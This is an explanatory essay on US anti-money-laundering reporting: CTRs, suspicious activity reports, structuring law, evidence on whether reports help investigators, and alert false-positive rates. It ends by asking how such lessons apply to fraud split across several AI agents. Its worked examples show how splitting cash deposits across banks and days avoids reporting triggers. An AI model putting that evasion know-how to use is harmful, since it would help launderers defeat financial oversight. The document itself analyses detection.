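# What anti-money-laundering reporting and information sharing suggest for detecting schemes split across AI agents

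## How banks report suspicion and how splitting a scheme defeats them

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds so that their holders can spend or invest them like honest income. A drug dealer cannot easily buy a house with a suitcase of banknotes. At some point the money has to enter a bank, so governments require banks to watch for it. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records on their customers and report some of their activity.

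Launderers have long avoided suspicion by dividing money among banks so that no single bank handles enough of it to worry about. A split scheme is an unlawful plan divided into steps that each look lawful to whoever handles them, and it does not have to involve cash. AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as filling in forms, writing to customers or sending payments with little supervision) can each perform one innocent-looking step of a fraud. Banks and their regulators have spent about fifty years trying to catch the cash version, with both successes and failures, but it is an open question how much of that experience applies to AI agents.

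### Two kinds of report

Banks comply with the Bank Secrecy Act mainly by filing two forms, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), part of the examiners' manual of the FDIC, a federal bank regulator.

A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer's cash deposits or cash withdrawals total more than 10,000 dollars in a day, whether or not it suspects anything. The Treasury set that threshold by regulation in 1972 and hasn't changed it. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, puts the inflation-adjusted equivalent at about 72,880 dollars in 2023 and calculates that a threshold at that level would have removed at least nine in ten CTRs in every year since 2014. Inflation has therefore brought a lot of ordinary business into the reports, and it has also made the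 threshold harder to stay under.

The suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on judgement. The legal test stands in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). It covers any transaction, in cash or not, that someone conducts or attempts through the bank and that involves at least 5,000 dollars, alone or added to others. The bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

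- the money comes from crime, or the transaction serves to disguise money that does;
- somebody designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act itself;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

"Reason to suspect" covers a bank that had the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion. The last condition leaves a gap, though, because it does not apply to a transaction with a reasonable explanation, and a well-made split scheme has a reasonable explanation for every step.

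Both forms go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* reports 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs. Casinos, securities brokers and money transmitters have similar duties to banks and also file.

The law pushes all of them to report. A bank that files a report has a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if it meets stated conditions, so the customer cannot successfully sue it for the disclosure. It may face a penalty if it fails to file a required report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties for breaches of the Act in fiscal 2025.

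Banks support this reporting with a compliance programme. GAO lists its parts as internal controls, staff training, independent audits, a designated person in charge, and procedures for verifying each customer's identity and monitoring the relationship afterwards. In 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators proposed rules to direct these programmes towards higher-risk customers, and the Federal Reserve's version would aim enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures. The law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), still listed them as proposals in October.

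### From a warning sign to an investigator's search

A red flag is a published warning sign that a transaction or customer may be linked to crime. FinCEN issues many red flags and invites banks to use them in their monitoring systems. In fiscal 2025 it published a dozen advisories, alerts, notices and trend analyses on subjects from deepfake fraud to oil smuggling by Mexican cartels.

A compliance department has to turn that prose into something a computer can apply. "Repeated cash deposits just under the reporting threshold" might become a rule that raises an alert when one customer makes three or more cash deposits of between 8,000 and 10,000 dollars within ten business days. An alert is an automatic flag from monitoring software, before any person has reviewed it. The bank chooses the numbers in the rule. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*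 (2025), issued jointly with four bank regulators, says that the extent of monitoring should match the institution's risk, given its products, locations and customers. Two banks may therefore run different rules, and a launderer whose deposits would raise an alert at one may avoid an alert at the other.

Banks find suspicious activity through their employees as well as through software, and a teller who knows her customers can catch activity that an automated rule misses. The examiners' manual, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* from the FFIEC (the council through which US bank regulators agree on examination standards), includes employee referrals and manual reviews of transactions among the sources of suspicion.

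For example, a florist's shop account normally takes in about 3,000 dollars of cash a week. The owner deposits 9,000 dollars one Monday, 9,200 that Thursday, and 9,400 the following Wednesday. No deposit exceeds 10,000 dollars and no two fall on the same day, so the bank files no CTR. But the third deposit meets the monitoring rule's criteria, so the software raises an alert.

An analyst opens it and looks at the account's history and what the bank knows about the business. She may also call the owner to ask where the cash came from. If it came from a run of weddings, say, and the owner has matching receipts, the matter ends. The bank does not have to write down why it chose not to file, which the agencies confirmed in 2025.

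If the owner has no good explanation for the deposits, the bank must file a SAR within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts that may justify a report. If it had no suspect at that point, it gets another 30 days, for a maximum of 60. If the matter needs immediate attention, as with laundering still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. It must keep its copy of the SAR and the supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators on request. If the deposits continue, the bank can file again. Under FinCEN's suggested schedule, it would file the second report 150 days after it first noticed the activity, though the 2025 answers made clear that banks may set their own schedule.

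FinCEN stores the SAR in a database. Months later, a detective on a narcotics case searches for the florist's name in BSA Search, FinCEN's query tool, and finds the SAR. Users at 464 agencies can use the tool, and they ran more than 2.5 million searches in fiscal 2025. Some federal agencies have the data in their own systems and ran another 61 million searches. Bankers and investigators disagree about how many alerts deserve an analyst's time and how often a search like the detective's makes a case.

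The order of the stages matters for split schemes because banks judge what is suspicious before anyone combines their reports. The FFIEC manual describes five interdependent components of a monitoring system, beginning with the identification of unusual activity, and warns that a breakdown in any of them can damage reporting. A search of FinCEN's national database can bring together reports from any number of banks. But apart from the automatic reports, the database contains only what a bank found suspicious in its own records. If no bank finds its own part of a scheme suspicious, the database will hold no suspicion reports for investigators to connect.

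### What the bank may say, and to whom

Federal law forbids a bank to disclose a SAR, or any information that would reveal that one exists, so the florist's bank cannot tell her about the report. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. The agencies say disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file.

Banks have been unsure how much this prevents them from telling customers. When regulators asked the public in June 2025 for ideas on payment fraud, commenters asked what staff could say to a customer who was under investigation or about to lose an account. FinCEN and the same four regulators answered on 2 September 2026 in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The statement creates no new law and restates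 the distinction in existing regulations between the report, which is secret, and the underlying facts, which are not.

So the bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction with the florist. It may ask about the source of her cash, warn her about schemes that use people's accounts to pass on stolen money, refuse a deposit, or close her account and explain that the closure may relate to suspected fraud. But it must not tell her that it has filed a SAR. A sensible customer could often guess, but the agencies do not treat sharing the underlying facts as a disclosure merely because somebody could deduce a report from them.

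Banks may likewise discuss a suspicious transaction with each other, and two banks may share the facts to prepare a joint SAR. Otherwise, a bank may not tell a bank outside its corporate group that it has reported a customer, though it can share a SAR within the group on terms that FinCEN sets. The confidentiality rule therefore allows more information sharing than its reputation suggests, and section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act separately shields registered institutions from liability when they share information about suspected laundering. However, the SAR rule does not require a bank to contact other banks, and a bank that sees only an unremarkable deposit has no reason to do so.

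### Structuring

Structuring means breaking up cash transactions to stay under a reporting threshold. It is the simplest split scheme, and in the United States it is a crime even if the cash comes from a legal source. Congress banned it in 1986 in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, after several federal appeals courts held that it was not a crime.

The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official explained that the casino had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check (a check drawn on a bank's own funds) without reporting it. The casino then supplied a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash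 transactions, Ratzlaf bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank. Prosecutors never claimed that he had obtained the cash illegally.

The trial court convicted Ratzlaf, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The penalty clause applied to a person "willfully violating" the ban, and the majority held that the government therefore had to prove both that Ratzlaf meant to avoid the reports and that he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg's opinion described ordinary reasons for structuring. A shopkeeper might bring 9,500 dollars to the bank twice a week because she thinks large-cash reports invite a tax audit. Other people might keep their deposits small because they fear burglars or a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an example from the Stamp Act of 1862, which taxed checks of 20 dollars and over. A careful man could legally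 avoid the tax by paying a 20-dollar debt with two ten-dollar checks.

After the decision, many pending cases collapsed because agents had seldom gathered evidence of what defendants knew about the law, and people already convicted flooded the courts with petitions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived entry in its manual for prosecutors. Congress undid the ruling the same year. For offences completed after 23 September 1994, the government has to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. Ginsburg's shopkeeper now commits a federal crime if her reason is to avoid an audit. According to the statute as reproduced in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the structuring accompanies another federal offence or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving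 more than 100,000 dollars in twelve months.

FinCEN defines the offence broadly. It covers transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by a person acting alone or with others. The agencies added in 2025 that the sums need not exceed 10,000 dollars at any one institution on any one day. The definition therefore covers the entire scheme, but the banks responsible for noticing it may each see only one part.

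In 1987 the Treasury introduced a separate rule specifically against structuring, now in the eCFR's *Aggregation* section. It treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution for CTR purposes. If the bank knows that several cash transactions are by or on behalf of the same person, and they total more than 10,000 dollars in or out during one business day, it must treat them as a single transaction and file a CTR. Cash received at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts towards the next business day.

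A bank's duty to aggregate deposits depends on its "knowledge". FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Owner* (2012) gives the example of a person who deposits 11,000 dollars in one day, 5,000 of it into his personal account. The duty arises only if the bank is aware that the same person made the deposits. Some institutions that GAO interviewed found these requirements unclear, and some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large aggregated reports on unrelated people were of no use to them.

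### Ninety thousand dollars at five banks

Suppose a man has 90,000 dollars from drug sales and accounts at five banks. If he deposited it all at once, the bank would file a CTR and probably ask him some questions. Instead, he splits the money into ten deposits of 9,000 dollars, two at each bank. How the banks respond depends on the timing of the deposits and on who makes them.

| How he makes the two deposits at each bank | What that bank has on its books | Does the bank owe a CTR? |
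|---|---|---|
| Both on Tuesday, at different branches | 18,000 dollars in one business day | Yes, if it knows both are his |
| One on Saturday, one on Monday | 18,000 dollars, all counted on Monday | Yes, if it knows both are his |
| One on Tuesday, one on Thursday | 9,000 dollars on each of two days | No |
| Both on Tuesday, one through a friend's account | 9,000 dollars from each of two customers | Only if it knows the friend is acting for him |

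In the first two rows he is careless, so all five banks file CTRs, which together account for the full 90,000 dollars. He can defeat the rule by waiting two days or by using a friend whose connection to him the bank does not know about. If he opened accounts at ten banks and made one deposit at each, the timing would not matter, because the rule never adds up cash across institutions.

The remaining report is the SAR. Each bank holds 18,000 dollars of his deposits, well above the 5,000-dollar floor, and their purpose fits the second condition of the legal test. But the bank has to suspect that purpose, and it has very little evidence of it. The agencies wrote in 2025 that transactions at or near 10,000 dollars do not by themselves require a SAR; there must be some further reason to think that the customer is avoiding the currency transaction report. Two deposits of 9,000 dollars in a week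 could be the takings of a busy restaurant. They would not set off the rule that caught the florist, which needed three deposits. If the man had made all ten deposits at one bank on ten successive business days, almost any monitoring system would have flagged him. Spreading them over five banks takes some travelling, but each bank then sees only two of the ten.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five banks has a one-in-ten chance of finding its own pair of deposits suspicious enough to report, and that the banks decide independently. The chance that at least one files is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The chance that at least two file, so that the national database shows activity at more than one bank, is about 8 percent. All five would file in one of every 100,000 such schemes. A single SAR on 18,000 dollars can still be useful, because an investigator with credible evidence can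 use section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act to have FinCEN ask financial institutions across the country whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. Agencies made 1,065 of those requests in fiscal 2025, a year with 4.8 million SARs, so most reports cannot be leading to one.

Lowering the reporting threshold makes splitting more laborious. FinCEN does this near the Mexican border, where an order it reissued in September 2026 requires money services businesses (such as check cashers and money transmitters) in certain zip codes to report cash transactions of between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. Someone moving 90,000 dollars through these businesses in amounts of 900 would need a hundred transactions. That is a lot of work for a launderer acting alone, but less of a burden for an organisation with many couriers. The lower threshold also produces reports on every local customer who cashes a paycheck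 of 1,000 dollars or more.

### An invoice fraud split among three AI agents

Fraud can also happen without anyone handling cash. Suppose a purchasing manager at a manufacturing firm wants to steal 90,000 dollars from his employer. He has an AI agent register a company. He gives a second agent, from a different supplier, the company's name and a list of repair jobs, and it drafts ten invoices for 9,000 dollars each. A third agent, which belongs to his employer's accounts department, schedules payment of any invoice that the responsible manager has approved. He approves all ten, although none of the repairs took place.

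Forming a company is lawful, and so is drafting an invoice from a customer's list of jobs. The third agent's only job is to schedule payment of approved bills. The first agent has a record of who owns the company but has no invoices. The second has the invoices but cannot check whether anyone repaired a boiler. The third has a record of who approved the bills, but the payee is one of hundreds of small contractors it handles. Someone would have to compare the first agent's records with the third's to discover that the man who owns the company also approves its invoices. FinCEN would have no report of the company's ownership either, because it permanently exempted US companies from reporting their real owners in August 2026, as Morrison Foerster reported.

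The three agents are in much the same position as the five banks, but in some respects they are worse placed to detect a scheme. Splitting work among several agents is normal and does not prove wrongdoing, whereas a bank that notices a customer splitting cash to avoid a report has already found a crime. Banks must also verify their customers' identities, so the five banks' records can be matched by name and taxpayer number. The Bank Secrecy Act gives the three agents' records no such shared identifier. The agents also have no equivalent of the CTR, because no fixed number of companies formed or invoices drafted automatically triggers a report.

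Banking has tried both of the obvious remedies. One is a suspicion rule, which requires a single institution, or a single agent, to flag or refuse whatever looks suspicious based on what it can see. The SAR requirement is a suspicion rule for banks. A similar rule for AI agents would have each of the three agents look for red flags in its own task. The invoice agent might ask for proof that the repairs happened, but the manager can forge a work order or have a fourth agent write one. A stricter rule could treat every newly formed company that sends out a run of identical bills as suspect, but it would also flag many honest cleaners and bookkeepers in their first year of trading.

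The other remedy is pooling, which means combining information from several institutions so that someone can see related steps together. If five banks compared their deposits for the week, they would find 90,000 dollars under one name, even if none of them had been suspicious beforehand. For the invoice fraud, the institutions are the employer, which holds the payment records, and the providers, which run the AI models and can see how their accounts use them. A match between the company's owner and the approving manager would expose the scheme, but to find it, someone would need access to both sets of records and a reason to compare those two people among all the others, nearly all of whom will have done nothing wrong.

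## The case that suspicion reports help investigators

The detective already had the florist's name from a narcotics case before looking her up. Defenders of suspicion reports usually have this kind of search in mind. They think a report can be useful even if it sat unread for years and never started a case. Critics count the cases that reports do start, and find very few. Both sides use the same few federal statistics, so much of the dispute is about what those statistics measure.

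Most of the evidence comes from FinCEN, which keeps the archive, and from two agencies that search it heavily, the FBI and IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI). IRS-CI is the law enforcement branch of the US tax agency and has about 2,000 special agents.

### What investigators use the reports for

Guy Ficco, chief of IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), made the defenders' case in the agency's press release *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026). He called Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) filings "essential puzzle pieces in identifying patterns, following financial trails and building cases". His agency searched the archive of filings in 94 percent of its cases in fiscal 2025 and ran more than 3.9 million searches, or about eight per special agent per working day if special agents ran them all.

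The reports mostly help investigators find accounts and people. Investigators told GAO that a CTR may name the person who carried a business's cash to the bank, which the bank's own records may not. In one complex laundering case, CTRs led them to more accounts. About three-quarters of the agencies GAO surveyed rated this account information as very important. It matters especially for split schemes, because an investigator with a name can search reports from all five of the launderer's banks at once, provided that the banks filed them.

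GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) has some of the best survey evidence. GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57 percent replied. It estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 used Bank Secrecy Act reports in that work, as did 59 percent of those who started investigations and 44 percent of those who worked on prosecutions.

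The last figure may be too low because of the confidentiality rule. An investigator learns from a SAR where the suspect banks, obtains the account records and passes those to the prosecutor, who may never see the SAR or know it existed. Officials told GAO that prosecutors can therefore be unaware of some of what the reports contributed.

Some officials also read reports without first having a name to search for. IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI) leads or joins SAR review teams in 94 federal judicial districts. The teams meet regularly, pick out reports worth pursuing and assign each lead to an agency. According to IRS-CI, they seized assets worth $385.4 million over fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

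### What the official figures count

The numbers that defenders of suspicion reports quote most come from FinCEN and IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. These numbers are easy to quote without their definitions.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4.8 million | SARs that institutions of all kinds filed in fiscal 2025 |
| 63.9 million | Searches of Bank Secrecy Act data in fiscal 2025, by police, regulators and national security agencies |
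| 88.6% | IRS-CI investigations opened in fiscal 2025 whose main subject had at least one report of any type |
| 11.7% | IRS-CI investigations opened in fiscal 2025 that began with a report |
| 98% | Conviction rate in IRS-CI cases from fiscal 2023 to 2025 that the agency recommended for prosecution and whose main subject had a report |
| 2,795 | FBI subjects "tied to" SARs or CTRs who were convicted in fiscal 2025 |

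So an IRS-CI agent will usually find a report on the main subject of an investigation, but the investigation seldom starts from one. Ficco's press release calls the data "often the first signal that something isn't right", which overstates how often investigations start from a report (11.7 percent).

The 88.6 percent figure measures only whether a report exists, not whether it helped anyone. Two-thirds of the investigations had a main subject with a CTR, but a busy restaurant owner can accumulate CTRs just by depositing the week's takings. The share with a SAR, just under 80 percent, is more telling because a bank had to suspect something. But neither agency says how many similar people who are not under investigation also have reports, so the figures don't show whether people under investigation are more likely to have them. The definition also doesn't separate reports that banks filed before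 the investigation from any that they filed during it.

The 98 percent conviction rate covers people whom IRS-CI had already investigated and recommended for prosecution. It is not the share of all reports, or of all reported people, that end in a conviction. The previous year's release, IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI releases FY24 BSA metrics, announces CI-FIRST initiative* (2025), applied the equivalent rate of 97.3 percent to "adjudicated cases", meaning those that had reached a verdict or other ruling.

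IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives an overall conviction rate of 89 percent for fiscal 2025, but suspicion reports probably do not explain the gap between that rate and the 98 percent. If 88.6 percent of cases had a report and 98 percent of those ended in conviction, the remaining cases would need a conviction rate of only about 19 percent to bring the average down to 89. The agency more likely calculated the two rates differently, and they cover different years.

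The FBI figures connect reports to outcomes even more loosely. FinCEN does not give the number of FBI investigations that began with a report. Besides the 2,795 convictions, it counts 5,957 arrests and 4,727 indictments of subjects tied to reports. The share of active FBI investigations linked to a report ranges from 15.1 percent for international terrorism to 47.6 percent for organised drug crime.

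FinCEN also surveys the people who search its database. About 1,400 of them responded in fiscal 2025. Of these, 91 percent found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86 percent had used it to open a new investigation or examination. According to a footnote, response rates were below 80 percent, which may limit the usefulness of the results. The rates may have been far lower than that, since GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) gives response rates of 2 to 10 percent for the 2018 to 2022 surveys. Investigators who never find anything in the database have little reason to respond, so the results may overstate its value. FinCEN told GAO in January 2026 that it had redesigned the survey and asked its contractor to check for this bias.

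### 28.7 million reports and 275 investigations

Anthony (2026) uses the same figures in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He compares the total number of Bank Secrecy Act reports of every type for fiscal 2025 with the number of IRS-CI investigations that began with one. He also cites an estimate that institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance. He concludes that the reports are nearly useless for finding crime and that it is time to end the Act.

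Anthony's figure of 275 investigations is slightly wrong. He took his totals from the IRS's yearly Data Book, which did not yet cover 2025, so he used earlier years to estimate 2,631 IRS-CI investigations for 2025. Of these, 11.7 percent, or about 308, began with a report. His 275 matches only those that began with a SAR, which were 89.3 percent of the 308. The headline therefore compares investigations that came from one type of report with filings of every type, three-quarters of which were CTRs. Anthony also treats the CTR figure of 9.2 percent as a share of all investigations, but it is a share of those that began with a report, so CTRs started about one investigation in a hundred.

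IRS-CI's annual report, dated two months before his article, gives the actual total as 2,792 investigations. About 327 of them would then have begun with a report: 292 with a SAR, 30 with a CTR, and about five with the form that shops and other businesses file when a customer pays more than $10,000 in cash. The CTR figure is plausible, since IRS-CI told GAO that about 35 cases a year came from CTRs between 2020 and 2022.

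These corrections don't help the defenders much, since even 292 investigations from 4.8 million SARs is only about one for every 16,000. The more serious problem is that the count covers only IRS-CI. It leaves out investigations by the FBI, Homeland Security, the Secret Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration, and all state and local police. GAO found that in 2018, agencies with direct access searched the database for about 133,000 cases. Nobody knows how many of those searches turned up anything, or how many of the cases started with a report, but the number gives some idea of how much investigative work happens outside the IRS.

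Anthony anticipates part of this objection. He assumes for the sake of argument that reports prompted all 5,957 of the FBI's arrests, then divides by 28.7 million to get what he calls an effective success rate of 0.02 percent.

### Why the division misleads

Calculating a success rate that way means counting each report as a separate attempt at a conviction, but one case can use hundreds of reports. FinCEN gives annual awards for investigations that made good use of the reports, and in fiscal 2025 agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions. Investigators on those cases reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, about 437 per case, and the cases produced 96 convictions. Anthony's method would give these cases, which agencies put forward as their best, a success rate of 0.6 percent.

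The award cases also suggest that investigators can piece together split schemes from evidence that no single bank held. On average, the reports in each case came from at least 38 institutions. However, nominated cases are exceptional by design, and FinCEN doesn't say how many began with a report. Collecting scattered evidence about a known suspect is much easier than noticing, without a suspect, that 38 institutions hold evidence of the same scheme.

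Agencies also open some reports only years after they are filed. GAO traced CTRs through FinCEN's search portal and found that agencies had opened 5.7 percent of them within three years of filing, 6.6 percent within five, and 7.6 percent within nine. Dividing one year's arrests by the same year's reports therefore leaves out some of the benefit. But critics can point out that more than 92 percent of the CTRs remained unopened in the portal after nine years.

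That percentage could be too low, because the portal's log misses searches in agencies' own systems and investigators who read what they need from the summary of results. It could also be too high, because a user can download 5,000 reports in a batch and read none of them, and the log will count them all as opened. These figures are for CTRs only, and Homeland Security officials told GAO that CTRs are less relevant to police work than SARs because CTRs largely record lawful business.

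Deterrence is another benefit of reporting. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed stressed that criminals know about the CTR and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many added that this pushes them into structuring, which banks can detect. Institutions noted structuring on SARs more than 900,000 times a year between 2019 and 2023. Conviction statistics don't capture deterrence, such as when a drug dealer keeps his cash at home because he fears a bank's questions. This benefit shouldn't be given too much weight, because it is unmeasured and could be used to justify any number of reports.

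Anthony has a better argument than his division. He asks why banks should send reports in advance if the reports are mostly useful once the police have noticed a crime, since the police could then get a warrant for the records. He repeats a story from William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, who was delighted to learn that the FBI used FinCEN's data and asked what for. The FBI found it a good place to get a suspect's verified name and address, so Anthony considers it about as useful as a phone book.

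Whatever the Constitution requires, a warrant may not work as well as searching the archive of reports. A warrant has to name a bank, and detectives often don't know which banks a suspect uses until they search the archive. GAO asked agencies what they would have done between 2021 and 2024 without currency transaction reports (CTRs). An estimated 91 percent could have used bank records, though 40 percent said this would have been less efficient. About 90 percent could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs), most of them just as efficiently. So investigators could probably manage with far fewer CTRs. The answers are weaker evidence against SARs, because SARs are one of the substitutes investigators would rely on if they lost CTRs.

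### Forty years without outcome data

Better records would have settled much of this dispute. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986) found that the Treasury did not know how much agencies used the Act in their criminal investigations and prosecutions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies were measuring outcomes such as how many reports led to investigations, but did not consistently share the results with the institutions that had filed the reports.

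In 2021, Congress passed a law requiring the Justice Department to state each year how often the reports contribute to arrests and convictions. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), none of the agencies that the department contacted for its first report supplied those statistics. The agencies mostly do not collect them, and they had trouble linking a report in one computer system to a verdict in another. The department's second report had more figures but still no outcomes for CTRs. When GAO surveyed agencies for its 2024 audit of CTRs, an estimated 13 percent tracked their use of CTRs. Twenty-three agencies explained how they tracked it, and only two of those tracked anything like a result.

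A government-wide count seems no closer than it was in 2024, when GAO recommended one and the Justice Department agreed. The job went to the department's Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, which were building a shared database of case outcomes. The task forces ceased operations in July 2025, and GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

A bank's compliance department that never learns which of its reports helped has no good way to improve its monitoring rules, but it knows that regulators can fine it for failing to file one. IRS-CI started the CI-FIRST programme in March 2025 to tell banks what its investigators find useful, and met more than a dozen global institutions that August. A reporting duty for AI providers would have the same problem unless investigators recorded from the start which reports they used, because adding that record later has proved very hard.

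### One report in ten in Europe

*From Suspicion to Action*, a 2017 report by Europol, the EU's police agency, at least estimates how many suspicion reports the police follow up. Banks and other businesses in the EU report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit, the equivalent of FinCEN. According to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti money laundering framework trends developments and recommendations*, these units received almost a million reports in 2014, more than 65 percent of them in just two countries, the United Kingdom (then an EU member) and the Netherlands. Authorities investigated only about 10 percent further, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

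In BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017), Rob Wainwright, then Europol's director, said the most surprising finding was how consistent the 10 percent figure was. Europol's remedy was for banks to send better data.

The ratios of one in ten and one in 16,000 are not comparable, because Europol counted reports that somebody followed up, whereas the American figure covers only new investigations at one agency. The European figure also does not describe a typical country, since two countries supplied most of the reports. The number of reports kept growing, however, so if the share that authorities investigated stayed at 10 percent, the number they investigated must have grown too. That is evidence against the idea that additional reports are worthless. But it may mean only that police forces were following up about as many reports as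 they had staff for, and that their staff grew.

### What happened at a bank that stopped looking

None of these counts measures what launderers would do if nobody watched. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, provides some evidence. From January 2018 to April 2024, it deliberately left most types of transaction out of its automatic monitoring, including most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network for payments such as wages and household bills. IRS Criminal Investigation puts the unmonitored share at 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns, but senior executives were enforcing what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not rise from one year to the next.

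At least three laundering networks took advantage, moving more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023, and employees described the bank as a "convenient" target. The Justice Department has charged over two dozen people, including two bank insiders. TD pleaded guilty in 2024 and that November was ordered to pay a criminal fine of $1.4 billion and forfeit more than $452 million.

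This is the best support in the record for the deterrence argument. Launderers could choose among thousands of banks, and three networks put hundreds of millions of dollars through one with a large gap in its controls. A launderer who can use such a bank does not need to spread money across five. Where banks do monitor, he has to pay for couriers and extra accounts, and laundering takes longer. This only partly helps against split schemes, because monitoring inside each bank also encourages launderers to spread their money across several.

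The case does not show how much of the $670 million better software would have caught, because the networks might have gone elsewhere and an insider can help a customer get past an alert. Even if all of the money had moved through the unmonitored channels, it would have been about one dollar in every 27,000 that passed through them, and the bank would still have had to find it.

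## The case that suspicion rules produce mostly false alarms

Very few bank customers launder money, so even a good monitoring system mostly flags honest people. This would be true even if regulators never fined a bank. Banks also have a reason to report activity they don't find very suspicious, because regulators can fine them for failing to report but not for filing a needless report. Better software would not remove that incentive. The first problem calls for better information about each customer and the second for different penalties, though critics of suspicion rules often treat them as one.

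### Why most alerts are wrong

Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be right. It depends on the base rate (here, the share of accounts that belong to launderers), the catch rate (the share of those accounts that a rule flags) and the false-flag rate (the share of honest accounts that it flags):

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)]

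Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to launderers. Its monitoring rule catches 80 percent of the launderers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. These rates are illustrative. A bank can't calculate the real ones because it doesn't know how many launderers it has missed.

The rule flags 800 launderers and 19,980 honest customers, a precision of 3.9 percent. Analysts would have to clear about 25 honest customers for every launderer they found. The rule is still quite informative, because a flagged account is about 38 times as likely as a random one to belong to a launderer. Most flags are wrong because honest accounts outnumber launderers' accounts by 999 to one. If 10,000 of the accounts belonged to launderers, the same rule would have a precision of 29 percent.

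Now suppose the launderers start splitting their money, and the catch rate drops to 10 percent. The honest customers behave as before, so the rule still flags 19,980 of them, and precision falls to 0.5 percent. The bank could loosen the rule, for example by raising an alert after two cash deposits instead of three. Suppose the looser rule catches 40 percent of launderers but flags 10 percent of honest customers.

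| Situation | Launderers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, no splitting | 800 | 19,980 | 3.9% |
| Original rule, launderers split | 100 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| Looser rule, launderers split | 400 | 99,900 | 0.4% |

The looser rule finds four times as many launderers but gives the analysts five times as many alerts. If the bank caught 10 percent of launderers and wanted half of its flags to be right, it could flag only 100 honest customers, or one in 10,000. Keeping the rate that low is very hard when a launderer's two deposits look like a restaurant's takings.

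This example understates the base rate at each bank, because a launderer who spreads money over five banks becomes a customer of all five. Suppose five such banks have 1,000 launderers each, and every launderer opens an account at the other four. Each bank then has 5,000 launderers, and a 10 percent catch rate gives a precision of about 2.5 percent. But a correct flag now covers only about a fifth of the launderer's money.

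### Where "90 to 95 percent" comes from

People who work in compliance often say that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false. The claim is hard to trace to an original measurement, but some survey data suggest a similar number. The best-known data come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks. Nineteen of the group's members reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts.

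If every SAR came from exactly one alert, 96 percent of alerts ended without a SAR. The true share could be lower, because several alerts about one customer may lead to a single SAR, or higher, because some SARs start with a teller's tip rather than an alert. The consultancy EY (2018) surveyed banks in Europe and the Middle East and found that the share of alerts that led to SARs had not improved since 2014.

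The 96 percent measures how often analysts close an alert without filing a SAR, which is only a rough guide to how often alerts are false. An analyst may have cleared a launderer who had a good explanation, and some SARs concern innocent people.

People also confuse false alerts with unused SARs. A SAR can be correct and still go unused because the police have no time for it. The Bank Policy Institute's survey has a separate figure for police follow-up, which is also 4 percent. This is the median share of a bank's SARs that drew follow-up inquiries, among the banks that kept records of police inquiries.

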